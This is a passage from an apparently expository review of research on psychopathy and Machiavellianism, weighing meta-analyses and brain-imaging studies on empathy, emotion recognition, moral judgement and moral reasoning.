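The deficit was about the same whether clinicians rated people's psychopathy (−.123) or people rated themselves (−.129). Both correlations were significant, so the small deficit does not come only from questionnaires. In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −.107 and not significant (confidence interval −.24 to .02), but it didn't differ significantly from the −.170 in community samples. Several of the clinician-rated studies compared psychopathic offenders with people outside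 prison, who may differ from them in schooling, drug use and much else, so psychopathy may not explain all of the −.123.

In Song and colleagues' pooled results, psychopathy had a correlation of −.146 with performance on tasks about beliefs and intentions and −.118 with performance on tasks about feelings, and the difference was not significant. These results don't support some researchers' view that psychopathic people understand what others believe or intend but have trouble with what others feel. Burghart and Mier cite a study by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam that did find this pattern, but it had only 28 psychopathic participants. It used stories in which one character unwittingly says something hurtful to another. Psychopathic offenders noticed and understood the blunder as well as a comparison group did, but they were worse at understanding how the hurt character felt.

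It is also unclear which psychopathic traits matter most. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, drew on 477 records covering 142,692 people. Antisocial groups scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than others on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. People high in psychopathy showed the reverse, with gaps of 0.22 for cognitive and 0.40 for affective empathy. Goodhew and Edwards similarly found that antisociality was associated only with lower cognitive empathy. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that interpersonal and affective traits were associated with slightly worse theory of mind (−.130) than lifestyle and antisocial traits were (−.112). The difference was statistically significant but too small to count much against the larger pattern.

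Tests of emotional intelligence are broader, covering how people manage emotions as well as how they recognise them. Some, called ability tests, have right and wrong answers, as an IQ test does, while others ask people to rate themselves. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, found that ability scores correlated −.21 with psychopathy and −.31 with Machiavellianism. They adjusted these figures upwards to allow for imprecise measurement, so the figures are not directly comparable with Song and colleagues'.

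Miao and colleagues' results depended heavily on the psychopathy scale. When they combined ability tests and self-ratings, emotional intelligence correlated −.43 with psychopathy on the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire that covers the whole dark triad, but only −.03 with psychopathy on the PCL-R, Hare's checklist. The Dirty Dozen gives a lot of weight to callousness. The near-zero correlation for the PCL-R fits the many null results that Larsen and colleagues counted in people rated on it.

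### Offenders compared with other offenders

The choice of comparison group may also help explain why the two 2025 reviews reach different conclusions. Prison studies often compare inmates with high PCL-R scores to inmates with low ones. If offenders in general are poor at reading emotions, both groups will do badly and the difference between them will be small. This explanation is plausible for cognitive empathy, where Campos and colleagues found a sizeable deficit in antisocial groups, but much weaker for affective empathy, where the deficit was only 0.11 standard deviations.

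Prisoners may also have more reason than anonymous students to give caring answers. If callous prisoners exaggerate their sympathy more than others do, questionnaires will hide a real difference. Faking can't explain the results of performance tests in the same way, because people have to know the correct answers to do well.

Since a PCL-R assessment already includes a rating of empathy, Larsen and colleagues conclude that clinicians' impressions don't match high scorers' actual capacities. Another possibility is that assessors mainly judge how people have treated others, while a test measures what they can do when a researcher asks them to. For example, a man who ignored his victim's fear during a robbery may still be able to recognise fear in a photograph.

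*Psychopathic individuals have the ability to empathize, they just don't like to* (Dolan, 2019) reports research by Petri Kajonius, a psychologist at University West in Sweden. Kajonius found that people with dark triad traits did not appear to have an impaired ability to empathise but were not inclined to use it. This could explain why questionnaires, which partly measure inclination, show larger deficits than tests do. If so, a psychopathic person might also do better when he has something to gain, but ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this because little is at stake.

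Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, makes two stronger claims. The first is that people diagnosed with psychopathy do not reliably lack empathy. This is fair if it means that the diagnosis is a poor guide to an individual's empathy. With Song and colleagues' correlation of −.123 for clinician ratings, about 54 of every 100 people in the upper half on psychopathy would be in the lower half on theory of mind, compared with 50 if there were no link. A court that inferred a lack of cognitive empathy from a high PCL-R score would be wrong nearly half the time. The second claim, that research has never corroborated any of the common beliefs about psychopaths, goes too far, because the same small correlation supports one of them. Neither face recognition nor theory of mind tasks can settle the question of affective empathy in offenders, because neither measures what a person feels.

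### Are Machiavellians good at reading people?

Al Aïn and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether manipulative people are good at reading others as mixed. It seems natural to expect that they would be, since a flatterer has to know what his target wants to hear. Among children, deceiving others was associated with better performance on false-belief tasks but worse performance on faux pas tasks. Among adults, one study found no link between Machiavellianism and theory of mind, another found a negative one, and some researchers have described Machiavellians as excellent mind-readers.

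Al Aïn and colleagues gave their 107 young French adults the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Each of its 36 trials shows a photograph of the area around a person's eyes, with a word for a mental state at each corner, and the participant picks the word that fits best. Guessing would get about 9 right, and the average score was 24. People who scored higher on the Mach-IV did worse, with a correlation of −.25. Someone one standard deviation higher in Machiavellianism would get about 0.6 fewer photographs right. The link was clearest for the items on cynicism (−.30). For the items on deceit, which come closest to actual manipulation, the correlation was −.12 and not significant.

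Larger bodies of evidence don't support the idea that Machiavellians have superior insight either. In the ten relevant studies that Shukla and Upadhyay pooled, correlations between Machiavellianism and self-rated cognitive empathy ranged from −.19 to .13. Their text describes all ten results as negative, but their table includes the .13, which came from 263 school and university students in Serbia. Miao and colleagues found a correlation of −.31 between Machiavellianism and scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence, which also points towards slightly poorer skill.

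Machiavellians may still be competent manipulators. Someone who reads faces slightly worse than average can still tell when a colleague is lonely or desperate for praise, and a willingness to exploit the colleague may matter more than unusual insight. The tests also use photographs of strangers, whereas a real manipulator can choose his target and study her for months. A recent large review, mentioned in Palo Alto University's extracts, raised concerns about the validity of the Eyes Test, and among Al Aïn and colleagues' participants, scores on the test correlated only .18 with self-rated cognitive empathy. Either people are poor judges of their own ability to read others or the two instruments measure different things. In both cases, we can infer little from empathy questionnaires about how the same people would do on a test.

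Machiavellians also report trouble with their own feelings. Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, and a habit of paying little attention to them. In the French sample, it correlated .42 with Machiavellianism, and the correlation was higher for difficulty describing feelings (.39) than for difficulty identifying them (.25). Burghart and Mier's pooled correlation between alexithymia and psychopathy was .21. One explanation is that people who can't tell what they feel have little basis for understanding others, and so treat them coldly.

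A correlation in 107 people can't show that alexithymia causes either the coldness or the manipulation. The more Machiavellian participants also reported more depression (.34) and less ability to feel pleasure (.40), so a general tendency to low mood might explain some of the link. Still, these results don't fit well with the popular picture of the Machiavellian as someone who understands everyone's emotions and is untroubled by his own.

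### People with dark traits and high empathy

Researchers call people who report both dark traits and high empathy "dark empaths". They identified this group through latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. According to Shukla and Upadhyay, dark empaths are less aggressive and have better well-being than people who combine dark traits with low empathy. But Shukla and Upadhyay define the profile inconsistently, once by high cognitive empathy alone and once by high cognitive and affective empathy. The difference matters because someone with only cognitive empathy might be a skilled and unfeeling manipulator, while someone who also has affective empathy would feel some of the distress he causes.

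It is not surprising that some people score high on both dark traits and empathy. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of −.35 means that about 39 of every 100 people in the upper half on psychopathy are also in the upper half on affective empathy. For Machiavellianism, with a correlation of −.29, the figure is about 41. A profile analysis can divide a smooth spread of scores into groups, so finding a group with both traits does not show that dark empaths are a distinct type of person.

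The lower aggression is more interesting, since we would expect it if empathy restrained people who would otherwise do harm. But dark empaths might be less aggressive because their dark traits are milder. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people with equally strong dark traits but different levels of empathy, preferably using records of their behavior as well as self-reports.

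## Brain scans and bodily responses

Brain scans and bodily measures could capture some of what questionnaires and emotion-recognition tests miss, because they record a reaction without asking anyone to describe it.

Most of the scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers might show someone a photograph of a hand caught in a door, then one of a hand safely beside it, and compare the responses. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, which shows more precisely when brain activity happens but less precisely where. Other researchers measure sweating or tiny facial movements. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* notes that people's facial muscles quickly copy an expression they see, and that this mimicry tends to go with higher empathy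 scores.

### Where theories locate the problem

Many researchers trace psychopathy to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps people learn what to fear. If it responds weakly, a child may not learn to connect hurting someone with a bad outcome. James Blair's theory also involves the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps people weigh outcomes. Kent Kiehl's "paralimbic" hypothesis covers more regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which respond to pain and emotion. All these theories predict weaker activity in these regions in psychopathic people.

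Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, tested the predictions by pooling 25 studies that had searched the whole brain. People with higher psychopathy scores had weaker activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate, as Kiehl's hypothesis predicts. But they had stronger activity in an area that included the right amygdala, and their vmPFC activity was not consistently weaker. They also had stronger activity in midline regions that usually become less active when people concentrate on an outside task. Poor attention might explain this, but Deming and Koenigs could not test that explanation.

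An earlier meta-analysis found weaker activity in the right amygdala, but Deming and Koenigs reproduced none of its findings. They attribute the conflict partly to different methods and rules for including studies. If those choices can change the result for the amygdala, neither meta-analysis is strong evidence about it.

Both also pooled the locations of significant results. A study that finds no link with psychopathy has no location to include, so this method can't show how often researchers look for a difference and fail to find one.

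### Mostly null results in the frontal lobes

Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, therefore counted the null results too. They covered the vmPFC, the anterior cingulate and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above them. Across 101 studies of brain activity or structure, 85.4% of the 1,573 tests were null. The table shows the 455 tests of vmPFC activity.

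| Psychopathy score | Weaker activity | Null | Stronger activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 200 | 7 |
| Interpersonal and affective traits | 8 | 110 | 3 |
| Lifestyle and antisocial traits | 11 | 96 | 5 |

If there were no link, chance alone should produce about 11 significant results in each direction. There were 15 for stronger activity, close to that number, but 34 for weaker activity. The tests are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but it is weak evidence of a small reduction in activity.

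Larger studies also found significant effects more often, as they would if there were a weak true correlation. In the smallest third of studies, which averaged 22 people, 6.4% of the tests were significant, compared with 18.3% in the largest third, which averaged 123. A true correlation of about .1 would make about 7% and 20% of simple tests significant at those sample sizes. In Larsen and colleagues' count of empathy results, however, the more powerful studies found significant effects less often. The significant results were also seldom in the same location. Of 22 peaks that researchers had labelled as vmPFC and linked to total scores, only seven lay mostly inside the region.

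In one of the largest studies, Fede and colleagues (2016) scanned about 240 incarcerated men while they made moral judgements. Deming and Koenigs list four locations where men with higher PCL-R scores had weaker activity and none where they had stronger activity. But all ten tests of the vmPFC, the region that theories of moral decision-making emphasise, were null. Even a clear difference in activity would not show that the psychopathic men reached worse verdicts, since people can reach the same verdict in different ways.

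The choice of psychopathy measure does not explain the null results. For vmPFC activity, 88.6% of tests were null in studies that used a version of Hare's checklist, compared with 90.6% in studies that used self-report. A meta-analysis compared the two kinds of measure on emotional tasks outside the scanner, using eight studies that had given both to the same people, mostly male offenders. Emotional responsiveness correlated at −.03 with total scores from clinical ratings and at .03 with total scores from self-report, and neither correlation was significant. But the tasks ranged from naming emotions to gambling, so averaging across them could hide a link with one kind of response.

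### Responses to other people's pain

Pictures of people in pain are a more direct test of affective empathy. Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review investigating a tolerance for pain and empathy*, found five such studies in the general population, with 254 participants in all. They conclude that people with more psychopathic traits have less brain activity in response to others' pain.

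The individual results are more mixed than this. In one EEG study of 118 people, those who scored higher on meanness had a slightly weaker late brain response to painful scenes (a correlation of −.21). In another study, of 39 people, those with higher psychopathy scores had a weaker late response when they focused on concern for the person in pain. But when they focused on sharing the pain, they had a stronger response on a measure that researchers often treat as a sign of simulating what another person feels.

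*The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy*, one of the five studies, compared 15 men with high psychopathy scores to 15 with low scores. Only the high scorers' responses differed significantly between painful and harmless scenes. Alshukri and colleagues count this result as evidence for a diminished response, although it seems to be evidence against one.

The confusion may come partly from combining traits that have opposite effects. In an fMRI study of 46 men, those with more interpersonal and affective traits responded less to others' pain in the insula and nearby regions, while those with more lifestyle and antisocial traits responded more. Each result held only when the researchers controlled for the other set of traits. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*,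 also found that the two factors of the PCL-R predicted opposite shifts in the connections between brain regions in female prisoners. But opposite effects at best partly explain the null results in the vmPFC, because most tests of the separate sets of traits were also null.

### Watching a hand, then feeling with it

None of these studies shows whether a weak response reflects a lack of ability. Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2013) tried to find out by scanning 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched short films of two people's hands. In each film, one hand caressed, hurt, rejected or neutrally touched the other. Participants first watched the films as they would watch a favourite film, then watched them again after the researchers told them to feel with the people shown.

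In a third part, participants experienced similar touches on their own hands. This let Meffert and colleagues identify the brain regions that respond to being touched or hurt, and then check how strongly the same regions responded when participants only watched. They call the response to watching "vicarious".

The psychopathic offenders had weaker vicarious responses than the comparison group when they received no instructions. The difference was much smaller when they were told to feel with the people shown. In Medical Xpress (2013), Gazzola describes psychopathy as perhaps "a reduced propensity to empathize" rather than an inability to do so.

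The two possibilities predict different behaviour. Suppose a friend tells the man on the train to imagine that the crying woman is his sister. If he has an ability to empathise that he doesn't normally use, he may now feel some of her sadness. If he lacks the ability, the suggestion will have no effect. The two possibilities also call for different treatment. A therapist might help him use his empathy more often if he has the ability, but would otherwise have to find him some other reason to treat people well.

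It may also affect how we judge him, because we are more inclined to blame people for not using an ability than for lacking one. But someone who doesn't use his empathy hasn't necessarily decided against it, since it may not occur to him to consider the woman's feelings. Medical Xpress also describes the possibility that these offenders are so callous when they harm someone because they have the capacity for empathy but don't use it spontaneously.

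An intermediate possibility is that psychopathic people can empathise only with unusual effort, so they usually don't. Meffert and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they show how the offenders' brains responded after an instruction but not how hard the offenders had to try.

The sample was also small. If the groups had still differed by half a standard deviation after the instruction, a simple comparison of 18 people with 26 would have detected that difference only a little over a third of the time. A ceiling effect is also possible. If the comparison group already responded almost as strongly as they could without the instruction, it would increase the offenders' responses more even if their capacity was lower.

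### From brain activity to feeling

Even a normal brain response would not prove that the offenders felt anything. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the claim that psychopathic people can empathise when instructed "somewhat speculative", because the evidence is purely neural. It also says the instruction asked participants to imagine what the person in the film was feeling, which someone could do using only cognitive empathy.

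Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, raised a similar worry and tried to avoid it by asking people about their own emotions. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Participants saw unpleasant pictures, such as snakes, burn victims and people crying. Before each picture, they were told to watch naturally, or to increase or decrease whatever emotion it caused. They then rated their emotion from 1 to 4.

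When simply watching, the high scorers had weaker responses than the other participants in parts of the frontal lobes and in the left insula, but not in the amygdala. When they tried to increase their emotion, their responses were no weaker than the others' in any region. This supports the idea of an unused ability to feel unpleasant emotions in general, such as disgust at a snake, but it does not show that they can feel for a victim.

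The ratings also show that brain activity and feeling can be only loosely connected. Across all participants, the average rating was 2.39 when they watched naturally, 2.77 when they tried to increase their emotion and 2.10 when they tried to decrease it. Yet activity in the insula and several other regions rose under both instructions, even though people reported feeling less when they tried to decrease their emotion. Some of the rise may reflect effort. In Shane and Groat's favour, the left insula was more active when people tried to increase their emotion than when they tried to decrease it, and activity in several regions rose and fell with the ratings from picture to picture.

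### Attempts to repeat the finding

Shane and Groat also describe a study by Arbuckle and Shane that is closer to Meffert's, because it asked participants to increase their concern for people in pain. Highly psychopathic participants again had weaker responses when simply watching, and the instruction reduced or removed the difference. Two research groups have found the same general pattern, although they used different pictures and instructions. Deming and colleagues note that the field lacks direct replications.

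Bodily measures add little support. Shane and Groat cite two studies that recorded physiological responses while people tried to experience or suppress their emotions. One found no difference between people with high and low psychopathy scores, and the other found only vague links between affective traits and heart rate.

There is also evidence that an instruction is not enough. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), by Jean Decety and colleagues, asked prisoners to imagine painful accidents happening to themselves or to someone else. According to Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), high scorers responded strongly in regions related to empathy when they imagined their own pain, but less than low scorers when they imagined another person's. In men with higher Factor 1 scores, the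 amygdala and insula responded less to another person's pain.

These prisoners were following an explicit instruction, so we might have expected a normal response if they only needed to be asked. But they were asked to imagine someone else being hurt, and the high scorers may have pictured the accident without trying to share the pain. Among the high scorers, those with higher Factor 1 scores also had a stronger response in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. This doesn't show that they enjoyed the thought of someone else's pain, because the region has several functions.

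Tests without scanners offer some support for the distinction. In studies described in *Rational, emotional, or both*, people with psychopathic traits did about as well as others when told to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when not told to. Dolan (2026), in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*, reports that such people may struggle to share emotions face to face even when they identify them accurately. Neither result shows that they could share the emotions if they tried.

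This pattern may not be specific to psychopathy. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people can also have relatively normal vicarious responses when instructions encourage such responses, and abnormal ones otherwise. If so, a failure to empathise spontaneously cannot by itself explain why psychopathic people exploit others, because autism does not involve the same tendency to manipulate and exploit.

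## Tests of moral knowledge and moral reasoning

A brain scan can't show whether someone knows that it is wrong to hurt people. But if psychopathic people rarely share others' distress spontaneously, they may have missed some of what other people learn from it as children. A child who isn't bothered by a classmate's tears may see hitting as just another thing teachers forbid. Psychologists have looked for signs of this by asking people which acts are wrong, and why.

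### Hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas to school

Most people would say that a child who hits a classmate and a child who comes to school in pyjamas have both done something wrong. In the moral/conventional test, researchers then ask them to suppose that the teacher allowed both acts. Most would then accept the pyjamas but still say that hitting is wrong, because only the rule about pyjamas depends on someone's authority. According to Blair, healthy children make this distinction from the age of 39 months, and people make it across cultures.

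*Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) describes the eight school stories that Blair used with adults in 1995. In the four moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, takes another's bag or smashes the school piano. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the researcher asks whether the act is OK, how bad it is from 1 to 10, why it is bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it. Each "no" to the last question scores 1 point, so someone who distinguishes perfectly between moral and conventional acts scores 4 on the moral stories and 0 on the conventional ones.

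### How a victim's tears could teach morality

Blair expected psychopathic people to fail this test because of his theory of a violence inhibition mechanism, which holds that people learn not to hurt others by associating harm with the victim's distress. Metapsychology's book review *The Psychopath* describes the underlying dislike of such distress as innate and common to many mammals. If a boy hits another child to get a toy and the child cries, the crying makes the boy feel bad. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains that this feeling acts as a punishment for hitting.

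A child who associates hitting with the victim's crying still thinks hitting is wrong when a teacher allows it, because the victim would still cry. Nobody cries when a boy wears pyjamas to school, so that seems wrong only while there is a rule against it. A child who responds weakly to distress doesn't find the crying unpleasant enough to form the association. He can still learn that adults forbid hitting, but he has no reason to think of it differently from wearing pyjamas.

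The theory therefore seems to predict that psychopathic people will say both acts are fine if the teacher allows them. Blair tested psychiatric patients with the legal classification "Psychopathic Disorder", as *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them. They did fail to make the distinction, but in the opposite way. (The pyjamas here stand in for his conventional stories.)

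| | Hitting, if the teacher allows it | Pyjamas, if the teacher allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | wrong | fine |
| Apparent prediction for psychopathic people | fine | fine |
| Tendency of Blair's psychopathic patients | wrong | wrong |

Blair's explanation was that the patients, who were locked up and hoped for release, wanted to impress the staff by showing how seriously they took every rule. He may be right, but then their answers are weak evidence of what they believed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, adds that the same answers could mean that psychopathic people think of all rules as moral ones, and notes that the sample was small.

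Blair also found that when the patients said why an act was bad, they were less likely than others to mention the victim's welfare. This is harder to explain as an attempt to look good, because "It would hurt him" is surely a more impressive answer than "it's against the rules". Perhaps it didn't occur to them. The evidence from children is less consistent. Blair's first study of children with psychopathic traits found no difference in how often they mentioned victims, while a larger one found that they did so less when the teacher allowed the act.

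### Making offenders choose

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test in which people could not look good by condemning everything. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), they gave 109 prisoners a list of transgressions, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify that half. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and scores on some parts of the psychopathy assessment did.

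A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .27, but less than a 20% chance of detecting one of .10. The null result is therefore good evidence against severe difficulty in telling the two kinds of wrong apart, but weak evidence against slight difficulty. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

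Levy argues that the new design also changed the question. Blair asked people for their own verdicts, while the new design asked prisoners to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can accurately report that a community considers it wrong to say the names of the dead without believing it is wrong herself. Similarly, the prisoners may have known how other people use moral language without sharing their moral beliefs.

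Telling the prisoners that half the acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. If a prisoner recognised four of eight acts as breaches of typical school rules, he could put the other four in the moral group without thinking about anyone's suffering. Intelligence would help with this deduction, and Levy reports that it explained 54% of the variance in performance. That would be a correlation of about .73, which is surprisingly high for two such different tests, so the figure needs confirmation.

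Levy also reports that prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet did worse. Blair's theory would predict this, and a total score could easily obscure it because the affective items account for only 8 of the 40 points. But a researcher who tests four facets separately has nearly a one-in-five chance of finding at least one significant result by chance alone. The finding justifies a larger study, preferably one that asks prisoners for their own verdicts as well as other people's.

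In a study of moral dilemmas described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some American online workers said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is linked both to people's personal standards and to their understanding of society's standards.

### Teenagers with less reason to pretend

Dolan and Fullam gave Blair's stories to 115 male offenders aged 13 to 18, in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. Staff could not see the answers, so the boys had less reason to seem reformed. Compared with boys who had low psychopathy scores, those with high scores were more willing to say that both moral and conventional transgressions were OK, and they considered the conventional ones less serious. Blair's adult patients had been too strict. The difference fits his suggestion that his patients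 were trying to look good, although the two groups also differed in age and much else.

Boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional acts as well as the others did under normal school rules, but they made less of a distinction than boys with medium scores when they imagined that the teacher allowed the acts. Dolan and Fullam don't report such a difference between the boys with the highest and lowest scores, though it should have been largest there if the distinction weakened steadily as psychopathy scores rose. They call their results only a partial replication of Blair's.

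Even a clear failure on this test would be hard to interpret. The test assumes that moral rules are serious, hold regardless of what an authority says and protect people's welfare, but Levy points out that a rule can have some of these features without the others. Pinching someone hurts them, yet it is probably less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A boxer can give his opponent permission to punch him. Some religious believers think that acts are wrong because God forbids them. This makes all of morality depend on an authority, but even if these believers are mistaken, they still have moral concepts.

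### Why Heinz should or shouldn't steal

The older tests, in Kohlberg's tradition, score the reasons people give. Kohlberg thought moral reasoning develops through three levels, each with two stages. The table gives examples of reasons at each level for the Heinz dilemma, in which a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug.

| Level | Heinz should steal the drug | Heinz should not steal it |
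|---|---|---|
| Preconventional: self-interest and punishment | he would be lonely without her | he might go to prison |
| Conventional: other people's intentions and authority | a good husband looks after his wife | the police and the courts forbid theft |
| Postconventional: general principles | a human life matters more than a property law | laws protect everyone only if people don't make their own exceptions |

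The Defining Issues Test (DIT) presents five dilemmas of this kind, each with a list of reasons for participants to rank. The P score measures how much weight they give to postconventional reasons, and the Personal Interest score measures how much they give to self-interested ones. A newer score, N2, is higher when people prefer principled reasons and reject self-interested ones. Since the test supplies the reasons, people only have to recognise a good one, which is easier than thinking of it. Someone could also rank a principle highly because it sounds noble.

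If psychopathic people never get beyond self-interest, they should do badly on such tests. The studies in Marshall and colleagues' meta-analysis had mixed results. In one, by Campbell and colleagues, people with more psychopathic traits gave more weight to personal interests and less to principles such as human rights. But in a 1977 study by Link and colleagues, psychopathic people scored higher than others on an interview devised by Kohlberg. Two further studies found no significant relationship, but they had only 10 and 40 participants. Their correlations, .59 and .30 in the direction of worse reasoning, were among the larger ones in the meta-analysis, so they are hardly evidence that psychopathic people reason normally.

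When Marshall and colleagues pooled the results for each score separately, people with more psychopathic traits had lower P scores (−.22, from five samples) and slightly higher Personal Interest scores (.11, from two). They found no significant link with N2 or with two other tests in Kohlberg's tradition. The differences between the scores could be due to chance, so they are not a good reason to trust the DIT result and ignore the others.

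It is also unclear whether coldness itself impairs moral reasoning. In Pennuto's study of 29 violent offenders, men with higher interpersonal, lifestyle and antisocial scores appealed to advanced reasons less often, but men with higher affective scores did so more often. If callousness impaired moral reasoning, we would expect higher affective scores to have the opposite effect. The affective result may well be due to chance because the sample was so small, but a larger study of students found a result in the same direction.

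### Coldness, selfishness and verbal ability

That study, *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017), gave 191 American undergraduates the DIT, two psychopathy questionnaires and a vocabulary test in which they chose synonyms for 40 words. The table shows how parts of psychopathy correlated with N2, before and after controlling for vocabulary. Asterisks mark significant results.

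| Part of psychopathy | Correlation with N2 | Controlling for vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and manipulative attitudes (LSRP Factor 1) | −.29* | −.26* |
| Fearlessness and social confidence (PPI-R) | −.18* | −.19* |
| Coldheartedness (PPI-R) | −.08 | −.07 |
| Self-centred impulsivity (PPI-R) | −.03 | −.01 |
| Impulsive lifestyle (LSRP Factor 2) | .03 | .01 |

Coldheartedness, the part of psychopathy closest to a lack of empathy, had no significant link to moral reasoning. Selfish attitudes had the strongest link, but the measures of selfish attitudes and moral reasoning overlap, so this result is better evidence of what the students valued than of whether they could understand a principle.

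Verbal ability made almost no difference to these results, but students at a selective university probably all have vocabularies good enough for the test. Prisoners vary more, and Dolan and Fullam's teenagers had an average IQ of only 86, even though the study had excluded anyone below 70. IQ clearly affected performance in the forced-choice study of prisoners, so prison studies need to control for it.

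### Which considerations people care about

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how relevant people find five considerations, called foundations, when they decide whether something is wrong: whether anyone suffered, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers disgust and the sacred. Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists who developed it, compares the foundations to taste buds. Giving little weight to purity is like preferring sweet food to salty food, and doesn't make someone morally incompetent.

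Marshall and colleagues pooled nine samples, with 4,294 people, in a separate meta-analysis.

| Foundation | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Harm | −.26 |
| Fairness | −.17 |
| Purity | −.15 |
| Authority | −.14 |
| Loyalty | −.07 (not significant) |

From their figures, the correlation for harm seems to be larger than at least some of the others, although they write that it is not significantly larger. Its 95% confidence interval (−.31 to −.21) doesn't overlap with those for purity (−.19 to −.10) or loyalty (−.15 to .02). Psychopathic people therefore seem to care less about most moral considerations, and especially about harm, as we would expect from Blair's theory.

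This evidence is partly circular when people describe themselves on both questionnaires. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, avoided part of the problem by using clinical assessments of psychopathy in 222 male offenders. Men with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to the other three foundations. A prisoner trying to look good would have the most reason to say he cares about harm and fairness, so this motive is unlikely to explain the result.

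The effect is still modest. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of −.26 means that about 42 of every 100 people in the upper half on psychopathy are also in the upper half on concern about harm. The comparison with taste buds is also less convincing for harm than for purity. Someone who doesn't think it matters whether people suffer is missing a moral reason found in nearly every moral theory, even if he knows that other people recognize it.

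Moral abnormalities may be broader in young offenders than in adults. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes abnormalities among juveniles that extend to authority, group norms and disgust. It suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may simply become better at presenting themselves well. But in Marshall and colleagues' main meta-analysis, the two adolescent samples had a correlation of −.22, meaning the more psychopathic teenagers did slightly better, though two samples are too few to settle the matter.

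### How much the average depends on the coding

The main meta-analysis, by Marshall and colleagues, combined results from moral reasoning tests and sacrificial dilemmas. Across 27 samples, psychopathy correlated at .14 (95% confidence interval .06 to .22) with what they call "moral deficits". This is the average of a significant correlation for dilemmas (.16) and a non-significant one for reasoning (.10).

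For the dilemmas, the researchers counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a deficit. This is contested, since utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, think the sacrifice is often right. Marshall and colleagues also remark that these choices are more rational by some definitions. If we reverse the sign for the dilemmas and count every result equally, the overall correlation changes from about .14 to about −.06, which would suggest that psychopathic people are very slightly better at moral judgement than others.

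The coding makes more sense if it means only that an answer is unusual, or if psychopathic people choose the sacrifice because they don't mind killing someone. But a researcher can't tell a person's motive from the choice alone. The two kinds of test also have little in common. In the student study, those who chose the sacrifice more often tended to have slightly lower N2 scores, with correlations of −.17 for dilemmas without physical contact and −.07 (not significant) for those with it. The separate results for dilemmas and for reasoning are therefore more informative than the .14.

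The average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = .06), and a test for missing small studies showed no clear sign of bias. Journals may still prefer papers that report a moral deficit. Two of the unpublished samples came from a manuscript by Gay, Hackney and Lilienfeld, who found slight correlations in the opposite direction among 121 students (−.07) and 206 other adults (−.13).

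The gap could also come from the type of test used. Five of the seven unpublished samples took only tests of moral reasoning, while 14 of the 20 published ones took dilemmas. If psychopathy is more closely linked to answers on dilemmas than to scores on reasoning tests, published studies would have higher correlations even if journals did not favor stronger results.

### Knowing that something is wrong and minding

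Of these tests of judgement and reasoning, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes closest to measuring motivation, because people report what they care about. But people who say that suffering matters may still cause it when they could gain by it. The situations in the main meta-analysis were also remote from ordinary life, such as having to decide whether to steal a cancer drug.

More ordinary examples don't seem to reveal a hidden deficit. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people judged how wrong everyday acts were, and their judgments did not correlate significantly with their psychopathic traits. But with so few people, the study had a good chance of detecting only a correlation of nearly .5 or stronger.

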